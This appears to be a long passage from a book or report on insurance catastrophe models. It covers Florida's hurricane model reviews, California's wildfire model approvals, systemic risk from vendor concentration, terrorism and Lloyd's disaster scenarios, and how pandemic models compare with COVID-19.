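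The Commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The 2025 edition has 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer. Vendors have until 1 November 2026 to submit evidence for each one. The Commission lists the gaps in the submissions in January 2027, and over the next three months the professional team visits each vendor to examine the model itself. If the team finds that a model doesn't meet a standard, the vendor can correct it during the visit, ask for a second visit, argue its case to the Commission or withdraw. The team may react to a proposed correction but must not tell the vendor how to make one, presumably so that it never reviews its own work.

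Vendors show their trade secrets to the members in a closed session. Staff clear the room, check the microphones and keep out phones and laptops, and the vendor collects everyone's notes at the end. Members then vote in public on each standard, and a model must win a majority on every one to pass the review.

Vendors also run the same tests and report the results on standard forms. They report average losses by ZIP code with no deductible, the damage from one hypothetical storm, and the statewide losses from the hurricanes on record. They compare modeled losses with claims from Citizens, although they are allowed to keep that form secret. They also estimate statewide losses at different return periods, using the hurricane fund's data on insured property. The Commission publishes the final submissions, so anyone can compare vendors on the same portfolio.

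An insurer that files for a rate increase must use an accepted model and may not adjust it. Acceptance covers only the options that the Commission approves for Florida, which keeps near-term hurricane rates out of home insurance prices there. The Commission held a workshop on near-term models in January 2009, according to the law firm Colodny Fass.

Florida also has a public model, developed at Florida International University. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* (Public.Law), home insurers must hand over claims and exposure data for it within 30 days of a written request. The Commission has accepted the public model under every edition of its standards since 2006. The model gives the state an estimate from a modeler that does not depend on sales to insurers.

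The latest edition adds two standards on artificial intelligence, one on its use in the model and one on its use in writing the software. Vendors have to present some of their evidence on the standard for AI use in the model in the closed session.

### What acceptance proves

Acceptance means that specialists examined the model, including parts that customers seldom see, and found that it met the standards. The Commission has also shown some independence from the firms it reviews. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007) reports that members rejected nearly all the changes private modelers proposed to the standards that year.

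The Commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, so its finding that accepted models are accurate is partly true by definition. It adds that accuracy cannot mean exact agreement with known facts. It also finds that simulating enough storms makes sampling error negligible, but errors in the rates and damage curves remain.

Accepted models can produce very different loss estimates. The Commission suspends a model's acceptance if the vendor discovers that the version its clients use differs from the accepted one by more than 1% in any ZIP code's average loss, but it sets no such limit on the gap between two vendors' models. RMS's model passed under both the 2004 and the 2006 standards, even though RMS raised its loss estimates sharply after Katrina and only part of the increase came from the near-term rates that Florida excluded.

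The Commission's acceptance of a model is also narrow, not a general endorsement. Claims Journal reported in 2003 that the RMS model had met all 48 standards then in force and had passed for the sixth year in a row. Two years later the vendors' models badly underestimated losses from Katrina, largely because of levees and storm surge. The Commission had reviewed RMS's model for residential hurricane losses in Florida, and it did not adopt flood standards until 2017.

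### California's wildfire review

California was the last state to let insurers set rates using wildfire catastrophe models (California Department of Insurance, 2025). In return, insurers must commit to writing more policies in high-risk areas. The state opened its first review on 2 January 2025, five days before the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out (*Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most*, 2025).

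The department finished reviewing Verisk's model by late July (Insurance Journal, *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model*, 2025) and Karen Clark & Company's by 1 August (Insurance Journal, *KCC Completes Review of California Wildfire Model*, 2025). Three days later, Moody's announced that its model had also passed. *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* (Torres, 2025) reports that the department's Model Advisor, Kara Voss, assessed all three against a new checklist.

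The department describes the process as thorough and open to the public. But three months after the first decision, Torres noted that the models and their methods were still not public. Florida publishes each vendor's submission with the secret parts left out, and its Commission judges the model while a different office rules on the rates. In California the same department does both. It also wants insurers to return to areas they have left, which gives it a reason to approve models quickly.

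Moody's passed review seven months after it had underestimated insured losses from the January fires. The error probably came from repair and claims costs. These affect a homeowner's rate as much as the chance of a fire does, but outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had examined them.

### When insurers share a model's mistakes

Only nine organisations have ever had a hurricane model accepted in Florida. Six passed under the 2023 standards: Verisk, Moody's, Cotality (formerly EQECAT), Karen Clark & Company, Impact Forecasting and the public model. Karen Clark founded both Karen Clark & Company and AIR, where Verisk's model began. Building a catastrophe model is expensive, but licensing it to one more customer costs little, so the market has room for few vendors.

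In November 2015 the London insurer Amlin and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied large-scale risks, published a white paper on the risks this dependence poses to the industry. Its 30 contributors included staff of AIR, RMS and the Bank of England, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015). The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* calls the reliance on vendors an "outsourcing of cognition". Insurers that license a model have less reason to employ people who could criticise it, and may come to trust a vendor more than its model deserves. In Leader's Edge (2015), JB Crozet, who ran underwriting modeling at Amlin, compared the danger to the US mortgage crisis, when "the whole market went at the same time" after the models of subprime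 defaults proved wrong.

Suppose 20 insurers each rely on one model, and any model has a 10% chance of containing an error that will ruin its users in the next big storm. If all 20 use the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. If they split evenly among four models with unrelated errors, the chance that all 20 fail drops to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least five fail rises to 34%. The expected number of failures is two in both cases. Using different models makes it more likely that some insurers survive to pay claims and take on new customers. A guaranty fund like Florida's also needs surviving insurers to charge.

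Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco studied the effect of model variety with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate firms act and affect one another. They argued that every model is sometimes wrong, but that it is much worse when everyone is wrong at once. According to the trade publication InsuranceERM, they concluded that a greater variety of approved models would be better for both insurers and customers. They could not test more than four models because computing time was limited.

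The benefit is smaller if the models contain the same errors, as they may when vendors fit them to the same short record. The working party cited a software engineering experiment in which teams independently wrote programs to the same specification so that a majority vote could catch errors. The programmers tended to make similar mistakes in the same places.

The working party also designed a scorecard that an insurer can use to rate its own contribution to the problem, from 0 (best) to 100. It has ten factors. Diversity of models, diversity of risks and competition in the insurer's markets carry 14 points each, and dependence on a few suppliers carries 11. Model diversity is a normalised entropy,

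H = −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ / ln n,

where xᵢ is the share of influence that model i has on decisions and n is the number of models. H is 1 when all the models count equally and 0 when only one counts. In the working party's example, an insurer uses three models and gives one of them five times the influence of each of the others. The shares are 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, and H is 0.72, which earns 3 out of 5 for risk.

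The weights came from expert opinion, a simulation and a pilot study of underwriters, because there is hardly any data on failures caused by models. The working party presented the scorecard mainly as a way to get people to examine their habits. A weakness of the entropy measure is that three models with the same error would score a perfect 1 if the insurer used them equally.

Regulators can unintentionally reduce the diversity of models that insurers use. The working party warned that when a supervisor has to approve an insurer's internal model, it may most closely scrutinize the models that don't match its expectations. An unusual model is then harder to defend than a common one, even if it is better.

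### Buying the lower estimate

Insurers may also choose models for the wrong reasons. According to The Decoder, an anonymous modeler told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is only one modeler's view, but it fits Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's observation that insurers were quicker to adopt model versions that lowered their loss estimates.

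Choosing the lowest estimate understates risk even if every vendor is honest and competent. Suppose three models are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20%. The lowest of the three will be about 17% too low on average. With six models, the lowest will be about 25% too low. More vendors therefore make the market safer only if insurers don't choose among them based on their estimates.

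A car insurer that charges too little finds out from its claims within a year or two. The working party noted that catastrophe insurers lack this correction. An insurer using a model that underestimates losses can undercut its competitors for a decade, and they may have to cut their prices too or lose their customers.

Insurers can also have an incentive to prefer high estimates, which help them justify rate increases. Florida's ban on adjustments stops insurers from raising an accepted model's loss estimates in a rate filing, but they can still choose the accepted model with the highest estimates.

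### Oasis and blended models

London insurers, reinsurers and brokers backed the Oasis loss modelling framework, partly to reduce their dependence on the vendors. Oasis is a non-profit organisation that publishes open-source software. A modeler supplies one table of each event's strength at each location and another of the damage caused at each strength. Oasis's program combines the two, samples the losses and applies the policy terms. Oasis also maintains a common format for exposure data, so an insurer can prepare its portfolio data once and run it through models from several suppliers. A small firm or a university team with a good flood model can then sell or share it without building the rest of the software.

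Insurers, reinsurers and brokers use Oasis more often alongside the big vendors' platforms than in place of them. Users can inspect its calculations, but a supplier can still keep its hazard and damage tables secret. All Oasis users run the same program, so a bug in its financial calculations would affect all of them. Such a bug would be less dangerous than a shared error about hurricanes, because policy terms determine the correct payout for a given loss, and an insurer can work that out by hand for a few test policies.

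An insurer with several models can blend them, and the method matters. Suppose vendors X and Y agree on everything except the rate of hurricane D, which is 0.002 in X's model and 0.006 in Y's. The insurer can average the two vendors' results, or it can take half of its simulated years from each vendor, which gives D a rate of 0.004.

| Measure, before reinsurance | X | Y | Average of results | Combined years |
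|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $1.68m | $2.26m | $1.97m | $1.97m |
| 1-in-200 loss | $84m | $144m | $114m | $84m |
| Average of the worst 0.5% of years | $108m | $144m | $126m | $132m |

No hurricane in either model costs $114 million. Combining years keeps every loss attached to a storm, so the insurer can still calculate its reinsurance recoveries and see which policies a storm would hit together. But the 1-in-200 loss then matches the lower of the two vendors' estimates, and an insurer that reported only that figure would seem to have ignored Y.

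Blending models reduces error less when their errors share a source. Averaging two models with independent 20% errors cuts the error to 14%. If half of the variance in each model's error comes from a shared source, averaging the two cuts it only to 17%, and adding more such models cannot bring it below 14%. Blending also understates risks that some models omit. If one of two models leaves out levee breaches, an equal blend includes them at half their proper rate.

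### Owning a view of risk

An insurer can form its own view of risk instead of accepting one vendor's figures or a blend of several vendors' figures. It starts by comparing what the model covers with what its policies cover, since the worst surprises in New Orleans and Thailand came from losses that the models left out. It then tests the storm rates against the landfall record, the damage curves against its own claims, and the financial calculations against policies it has worked out by hand.

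Suppose claims from one hurricane were 30% above the modeled loss for the town's insurer, after correcting for the winds and the house values. The insurer thinks the vendor's damage curves could be off by about 20% either way, and that claims from a single storm can be used to measure the error only to within about 40%. The usual method is to weight each source by the inverse of its squared error. This gives the claims a weight of one-fifth, so the insurer should raise its curves by 6%, not 30%. Even ten thousand claims from that storm would not make the estimate much more precise, because the same mistakes about wind or settlement practices affect all of them. Four storms with the same result would justify raising the curves by 15%.

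The insurer should then apply the correction at the step where the error occurs. Raising all damage by 15% increases its net loss from hurricane D from $84 million to $106.5 million, because the reinsurance has run out. Multiplying the final net loss by 1.15 would give only $96.6 million. For hurricane C, the same shortcut would give $46 million, but the correct figure is still $40 million.

For each adjustment, the insurer records the evidence, the effect on the average annual loss and the 1-in-200 loss, who approved it, and what would lead the insurer to reverse it. The insurer also keeps the vendor's unadjusted result. Otherwise, a few years and two model versions later, nobody may know whether a 10% increase for surge is still needed or whether the vendor has since added surge to the model.

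An insurer that is free to adjust a model can keep adjusting it until it likes the answer, even without outright dishonesty. The working party cited JP Morgan, where a spreadsheet error in 2012 halved the volatility in a new risk model and made the bank's trading look safer. Managers wanted a lower figure at the time, so they had no reason to look for a mistake. An analyst who investigates every result that seems too high and accepts every result that seems low will end up with a low estimate, even if each correction is right.

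Florida bans adjustments in rate filings, which also stops an insurer from correcting an error it has good evidence for. US capital rules are looser because they let an insurer use its own model with permission. Inside the company, an underwriter whose bonus depends on premiums should not approve the adjustments. The insurer can also check a random sample of results that look normal. An insurer gets the scorecard's best mark for this if it carefully checks at least one in ten of these results. The working party's fictional company checks one in a thousand.

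The log also allows a simple test. If adjustments were equally likely to raise or lower the estimated loss, at least eight out of ten would lower it only about 5% of the time. A lopsided log is a good reason to have someone else review the evidence, though it does not prove bias, because the vendor's estimate could be too high.

These checks protect one insurer at a time. The working party's guidelines also call for stress tests of the whole industry, such as estimating the effect of a major flaw in a widely used model. Only a regulator could run that test properly, because an insurer doesn't know how heavily its competitors and reinsurers depend on the same model.

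## Scenarios for risks without a frequency: terrorism models and Lloyd's disaster scenarios

The hurricane rates in an event set are uncertain, but a modeler can at least count past landfalls. There are almost no past truck bombings in Manhattan to count, although engineers can estimate fairly well how one would damage nearby buildings. An insurer can ask experts to estimate a rate, or do without one and calculate what a specified event, called a deterministic scenario, would cost.

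### Terrorism models after September 11

Before 11 September 2001, US commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of it. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector*, note that nobody had modeled how much insured value was concentrated in central Manhattan. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised premiums steeply because they lacked the data to model or price it, according to a U.S. House of Representatives committee report (2026).

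RMS launched a terrorism model in September 2002. It has the same parts as a hurricane model, but its event set pairs targets with types of attack. RMS now lists nearly 10,000 targets in 18 countries and more than 30 types of attack, from conventional bombs to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Insurers mainly use three terrorism models: RMS's, Verisk's Touchstone and Sunstone. For a bomb, Sunstone applies damage in rings around the explosion, from 100% at the centre to 1% at the edge, whatever the buildings are made of. The other two adjust for each building's construction and use. RMS's model also simulates building collapse and sorts injuries by severity, from those that need only medical care to permanent disability. Insurers need these injury estimates for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work.

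The models also differ in which attacks they include. The smallest bomb is 272 kg in RMS's model and 226 kg in Touchstone. Only Sunstone covers shootings and trucks driven into crowds, which have been common in the West in recent years. The other two models leave them out because their designers were interested in catastrophic property losses.

### Where the rates come from

RMS first assigns a relative likelihood to every pair of target and attack. Slides by RMS (2010) list the factors, including the target's value to an attacker and the difficulty of organising the attack. RMS then estimates how many attacks terrorists attempt in a year, lowers that number to account for plots the authorities stop, and adds the chance of several attacks at once. Much of this information came from experts. Insurance Journal reported in 2002 that RMS had questioned senior US officials from a CIA-sponsored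 forum.

Modelers estimate the relative likelihoods using game theory, the mathematics of decisions by people who respond to one another. *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, an early proposal, argued that terrorism differs from other perils because it involves intelligence and intent, and that modelers should borrow from wartime operations research. In such a model, guarding one building better shifts some of the probability of attack to less protected ones.

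Small disagreements among the experts can change the estimated rate a great deal. If terrorists plan three large attacks a year and the authorities stop 95% of them, one succeeds about every seven years. If the authorities stop 98%, one succeeds about every 17 years. Ten years without a large attack would hardly help show which estimate is right, because it rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year.

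In July 2012, RMS cut its estimate of planned large attacks on the United States from four a year to three, after consulting an expert panel and ten years of data on arrests and foiled plots. Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014) reports that this was the only change to the model and that it lowered the average annual loss by 19%.

A terrorism model that gets the total number of attacks wrong can still compare portfolios correctly, but not if it gets the distribution of attacks across targets wrong. RMS places more than 75% of the expected US loss in New York, Chicago, Washington, Los Angeles and San Francisco. An insurer with most of its insured buildings in Atlanta therefore looks safe, but its risk is understated if an attack there is more likely than RMS assumes.

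Engineers can sometimes estimate the rate of an event that has never happened. According to the U.S. Treasury, a 1957 government study of reactor accidents described scenarios with property damage from $500,000 to about $7 billion. In 1975 the Rasmussen Report estimated the probability of core meltdowns by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Regulators later extended the method to earthquakes and windstorms, but in those years they left out deliberate attacks.

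### Why critics distrust the rates

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticises government analysts, but much of its argument applies to insurers. An attacker who learns how experts rank the possible attacks might avoid the ones they think most likely, which would make the ranking wrong. Or he might choose the one they think most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking come true.

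That objection is weaker against a vendor's confidential model, which terrorists are unlikely to see. Brown and Cox have a stronger one, which applies even if the attacker never sees the model. Suppose everyone agrees that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B 60%. The attacker can try only one, and he may be able to do some research before choosing. If he finds that both would work, he prefers A.

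| What the attacker can find out first | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Chance that A is attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 30% |

An insurer whose buildings all stand at target A faces a 0%, 12% or 30% chance of loss, even though its experts judged both plans correctly. To know which figure applies, it would have to know what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox recommend preparing for the worst case across the whole range of probabilities instead of relying on one.

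RMS replies that its game-theory results have been highly consistent with the plots and successful attacks that followed. This is a vendor's account of its own model, and a list of famous buildings in large cities might have matched many of the same plots. The claim concerns targets and weapons, so it is not evidence that the model's estimate of attacks per year is right.

### Adding up exposure around a target

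Insurers have generally relied more on the parts of these models that don't need an attack rate. The program draws a ring around a point, most often with a radius of 250 metres, adds up what the insurer could owe for everything inside it, and searches for the ring with the highest total. An insurer willing to risk $300 million in one place can then check whether insuring another office tower would exceed that limit.

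Even this sum depends on the method. RMS uses a grid of rings that don't overlap, so two towers 300 metres apart, each insured for $150 million, can fall into different rings, and the program reports $150 million for each. But a bomb halfway between them would be only 150 metres from both. Touchstone and Sunstone search for the point with the most insured value around it, and would report $300 million.

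A ring total overstates the loss from most bombs, because buildings near the edge suffer little damage. It can greatly understate the loss from a radiological attack. If the wind spread the material over a quarter circle with a 10 km radius, the contaminated area would be 400 times as large as a 250-metre ring.

### The federal backstop and its annual scenario

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 as a temporary measure and has renewed it four times, most recently until the end of 2027. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial policy, and the government shares the losses from any attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism.

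An insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of the previous year's premiums on those policies. If the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible. An insurer with $500 million in premiums that lost $300 million would pay the first $100 million and a fifth of the rest, for a total of $140 million. The programme caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. The U.S. Treasury cites RMS scenarios for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks with losses as high as $625 billion.

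The government charges no premium in advance and instead recovers its money after an attack through surcharges on commercial policies, so it never has to estimate how often attacks happen. The surcharges total 140% of what it paid out unless the industry's own losses are very large. Insurers do charge for terrorism coverage, about $3.6 billion in 2025. The charge on workers' compensation policies, which are not allowed to exclude terrorism, is based partly on terrorism models. Where insurers add this charge, it ranges from 0.3% of the premium in Vermont to 19% in the District of Columbia.

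Each year insurers must report their terrorism premiums, where the risks they cover are located, how many customers buy the cover, and how much reinsurance they hold. Larger insurers, foreign insurers and captives (insurers that companies set up to cover themselves) must also estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which proposes similar exercises for AI risks, quotes the 2024 scenario. In it, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday on a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal. The blast spreads the caesium over 200 metres, and a light wind carries it about 10 km to the north-east.

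Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business income and medical costs for every insured worker in the area. They then divided the total among themselves, their reinsurers and the government. The table shows the insurers' combined estimates for the four most recent scenarios.

| Scenario | Insured loss | Government pays | Captives' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2023 | $4.3bn | $1.5bn | 39% |
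| Atlanta, 2024 | $10.1bn | $4.5bn | 57% |
| Newark, 2025 | $1.5bn | $0.3bn | 27% |
| Ashburn, 2026 | $14.6bn | $4.8bn | 32% |

Captives collect only about 5% of the premiums the programme covers, but they would bear more than half of the Atlanta loss. Their deductibles are small, so nearly all of the government's money would go to them. The large US insurers would get nothing because their losses would stay within their deductibles. These totals are too low because small insurers don't answer the question and the question leaves out liability claims, which made up an estimated 12% of losses from the 2001 attacks.

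The 2026 scenario, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, produced about $1.6 billion in property damage and workers' compensation and $12.9 billion in cyber claims. Captives expected to pay only $38 million for the physical damage and injuries, but $4.7 billion for cyber losses. A ring drawn around the data centres would have missed most of these losses because, as with the flooded Thai factories, the customers who depend on them are elsewhere.

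### Lloyd's realistic disaster scenarios

Lloyd's introduced its scenarios in the 1990s, after asbestos claims and a run of catastrophes had nearly destroyed the market. According to *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, every syndicate reports its estimated loss from each event on a compulsory list, and Lloyd's monitors the total. Nine of the events are natural disasters, including a Florida windstorm, a California earthquake, a UK flood and two Atlantic storms in succession. The others are terrorism and cyber attacks. Syndicates report more specialised events, such as an aviation collision, only if the loss would pass a threshold. They must also invent two scenarios, Alternatives A and B, for large losses that the others don't capture.

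A natural disaster scenario typically specifies the footprint, the loss to the whole industry, and secondary effects to allow for, such as flooding or higher repair prices. Syndicates can use the industry loss to roughly check their own estimates. If a storm costs the industry $100 billion and a syndicate has 0.2% of the market in its path, its proportional share is $200 million, so an estimate of $50 million needs explaining.

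Suppose the town's insurer were a Lloyd's syndicate, and Lloyd's specified a scenario in which hurricane D struck and repair prices rose 25%. The loss would be $181.5 million gross and $121.5 million net. For 2026, Lloyd's told syndicates with their own internal models to keep gross scenario losses within 80% of their capital plus expected profit, and final net losses within 30%. The syndicate would need $227 million in capital plus expected profit to meet the gross limit and $405 million to meet the net one. It could also buy more reinsurance to reduce its net loss.

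The limit applies no matter how unlikely the storm is. The syndicate's 1-in-200 net loss is only $40 million, because hurricane D comes once in 500 years. Lloyd's collects the probabilistic figures from the same syndicates. For 2027, it also asks for their exposure to war and to nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and for a written description of Alternatives A and B.

### What one scenario can and cannot tell an insurer

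Suppose the town's insurer also covers offices around a railway station, and a truck bomb there would cost it $200 million before reinsurance. If the bomb's annual rate is below 0.003, or about once in 333 years, the insurer's 1-in-200 loss remains $84 million whether or not the model includes the bomb. A disaster scenario shows managers the $200 million loss, so they can judge whether the company could survive it.

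They still can't work out what to charge. At a rate of one in 100 years, the bomb adds $2 million to the average annual loss, more than all the town's hurricanes. At one in 10,000 years, it adds $20,000. Even if they knew the rate of this one bomb, the price would also have to cover attacks of every size everywhere else the insurer has customers.

Scenario lists have weaknesses too. A syndicate that reports on the same Florida windstorm every year may give less thought to disasters that aren't on the list. It can also sell policies just outside the storm's footprint, or buy reinsurance that pays mainly for that storm. Either step lowers its reported loss but may leave its risk unchanged.

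Changing the events helps with both problems. The notice for the 2026 data call in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the terrorism programme has used a new scenario every year. But this means the totals can't be compared. The Newark and Ashburn losses differ almost tenfold, mostly because the attacks were different, so there is little to learn from them about whether insurers' exposure grew. Lloyd's keeps most of its list and adds to it. According to Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026), it was developing scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop". Carpenter and colleagues would also keep the people who write scenarios independent of the underwriters who estimate the losses.

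In a reverse stress test, an insurer starts from its own failure and works out what could cause it, which makes it harder to arrange the portfolio around a known event. Suppose the town's insurer has $100 million of capital, and its net loss reaches that figure when damage to the houses totals $166 million. Hurricane D does $150 million of damage, so D followed by an 11% rise in repair prices would be enough. If the insurer tested only the standard version of D, it would find a net loss of $84 million and think itself safe. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right causes.

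In May 2026 Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, ran a live exercise called DyGIST, releasing the scenario to firms in instalments over three weeks. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) reports that the regulator framed it as a "fire drill" and was interested in how well firms prepared and responded, not in validating their models. Because firms learned of events as the exercise went along, they had little chance to rearrange their policies around them. They also had to estimate losses from incomplete information, as insurers did in the days after Hurricane Andrew.

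## Pandemic models and COVID-19

There have been too few pandemics to estimate their rate well. Vendors began selling probabilistic pandemic models in the mid-2000s, mainly to life and health insurers. Some of the simulated pandemics were deadlier than COVID-19, but the models estimated claims for illness and death, while many of the largest claims in 2020 came from cancelled events and closed businesses.

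### How the models worked

RMS announced an influenza model in May 2006. The version it released the following February had nearly 2,000 scenarios and covered 31 countries, according to Business Insurance's *RMS introduces risk model for flu pandemic* (2007). AIR Worldwide (2013) followed with a model containing more than 18,000 simulated influenza pandemics. Insurance Journal reported that by 2016 AIR's model covered nine pathogens or groups of pathogens, including coronaviruses, and the World Bank had chosen AIR to model its pandemic bonds. The third main modeler was Metabiota, an epidemic-risk firm in San Francisco.

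AIR Worldwide's *The AIR Pandemic Model* describes an event set of 500,000 simulated years with nearly a million outbreaks. For each outbreak, the program draws a starting place, a transmissibility and a virulence, which determines how many of the sick die. Influenza outbreaks are more likely to start where many people live near pigs and poultry.

The program then simulates the spread. It sorts the people in each place into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed, meaning recovered, dead or vaccinated. In the simplest version,

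new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population, and β the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying β by the number of days a person stays infectious gives the basic reproduction number, R₀. According to Fullam and Miller (2016), in *Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, AIR's model does this for seven age groups and both sexes. Flights and commuting carry the infection from place to place, while vaccines, antiviral drugs and travel restrictions slow it.

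AIR Worldwide (2016) published one influenza pandemic from the event set as an example. It has an R₀ of 2.2, and about 0.8% of the sick die. The outbreak starts in southern Russia, makes 2.6 billion people ill and kills 22.8 million. In a simple model with no countermeasures, the share of people infected, z, solves z = 1 − e^(−R₀z), which gives 84%, or about 6.2 billion people, for an R₀ of 2.2. AIR's count of the sick is much lower, partly because some infections cause no symptoms and partly because a vaccine arrives after six months. The modeled death toll therefore depends heavily on how the modeler expects people to respond.

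To estimate life insurance claims, the modeler multiplies the deaths in each age group by the share of people insured and the average benefit. Fullam (2015) points out that the modeler also has to assume how the death rate of insured people compares with everyone else's.

### Rates from four pandemics

Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in a century is one every 25 years, but a count of four is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate anywhere from one in 10 years to one in 90 years. The range of severity is even wider. *Pandemics*, Metabiota's account of its method by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, gives 0.2 to 0.8 deaths per 10,000 people for 2009 and 111 to 555 for 1918.

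AIR reported that its modeled death rates compared well with those of all four pandemics, after it lowered the 1918 rate to allow for modern medicine. This is a weak test because the modelers had also used past pandemics to choose the model's inputs.

The vendors disagreed most about the tail. RMS put the chance that the next influenza pandemic would be worse than 1918 at 20% (Infection Control Today, *Risk Management Solutions Estimates a 20 Percent Probability of Next Influenza Pandemic*, 2006). If a pandemic occurs every 25 to 30 years, that means one worse than 1918 every 125 to 150 years. Metabiota put the annual chance of matching 1918's death rate below 0.02%, or less than once in 5,000 years. RMS may have been comparing how dangerous the viruses were, not how many people would die with modern treatment, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than thirtyfold. Manheim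 argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (2018) that the chance of a very large natural pandemic was more uncertain than either earlier analyses or the historical record suggested.

### The pandemic charge in European capital rules

Solvency II's standard formula requires life insurers to hold enough capital for an extra 1.5 deaths per 1,000 policyholders over the next year. An insurer with 100,000 customers, each covered for $200,000, would need enough capital to cover 150 more deaths, which is $30 million in claims minus whatever it had already set aside for those policies.

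The figure came from CEIOPS (2009), the committee of European supervisors that preceded EIOPA. It relied on a 2007 Swiss Re study that put the 1-in-200-year influenza pandemic at 1.0 to 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 insured people in most developed countries. CEIOPS acknowledged that the study covered only influenza and might not allow enough for bird flu jumping to humans. It thought correcting these weaknesses would probably raise the figure, and noted that the 1918 pandemic had killed more than 5 people per 1,000. It still chose 1.5, partly because it had made the test stricter by not letting insurers offset their life claims with the money they save when annuity holders die. It disallowed this offset because influenza pandemics had mostly killed young, healthy people.

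### Where COVID-19 falls on the earlier curves

Metabiota's 2017 curve for influenza gave a 1% annual chance of at least 5.9 million deaths worldwide, a 0.5% chance of at least 11.2 million and a 0.2% chance of at least 22.0 million. COVID-19's return period on that curve depends on which deaths one counts. The return periods in the table are based on World Health Organization figures for 2020 and 2021 and are interpolated between the curve's published points.

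| Deaths counted | Number | Return period on the 2017 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 5.4 million | About 90 years |
| Direct deaths, reported or not | 11–12 million | 200–220 years |
| All excess deaths | 14.8 million | About 280 years |

Direct deaths are the best match for the curve, which counts deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The true number of direct deaths should be somewhat higher, since the count stops before China's deaths rose sharply in December 2022. The curve covers only influenza, and Madhav and colleagues had expected coronaviruses to do less harm because they often needed closer contact to spread.

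The pandemic was much less unusual on AIR's curve. AIR gave its example pandemic with 22.8 million deaths a return period of about 100 years, so one with half as many deaths would probably be more frequent. This assumes that pandemics rank in roughly the same order by deaths as by insured loss, the measure AIR used for its return period.

An event expected once in 200 years had about a 7% chance of occurring in the 14 years after RMS's first model, and one expected once in 40 years had a 30% chance. COVID-19 is therefore moderate evidence that the rate is higher than Metabiota's estimate. A later chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, puts the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, or once in 33 to 50 years. A separate study of 400 years of outbreaks found a rate of about 2%, according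 to ITIJ's *Study reveals likelihood of further pandemics is increasing*.

Adding coronaviruses explains only part of this revision. The model's average annual deaths rose from about 230,000 for influenza alone to 2.5 million for influenza and coronaviruses combined. Influenza accounts for nearly two-thirds of the new figure, so its average rose about sevenfold. The modelers had also corrected for unreported deaths and updated the population data. For an insurer that relied on the 2017 curve, the estimated chance of a COVID-sized pandemic would have risen four- to sixfold.

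### Insured lives and everyone else

The World Health Organization's estimates of excess deaths can be compared with the Solvency II charge of 1.5 per 1,000:

| Region | Excess deaths per 1,000 people, 2020–21 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| United States | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| North Atlantic, excluding the US | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| World | 1.9 | 1.0 |

COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who have less life insurance, and insured people tend to be healthier and wealthier than average. If insured people had died at the same rate as everyone else, US insurers would have come close to a 1-in-200-year loss two years in a row. US life insurers paid about $78 billion in death benefits in 2019, $90 billion in 2020 and $100 billion in 2021. The combined increase over 2019 was roughly $37,000 for each of about 930,000 excess deaths, and some of it would have happened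 anyway. AIR's example assumed $33.8 billion in claims from 293,000 US deaths, or $115,000 each. A modeler who predicted the number of US deaths perfectly, but used the ages in AIR's example, would have estimated about three times the actual increase in claims.

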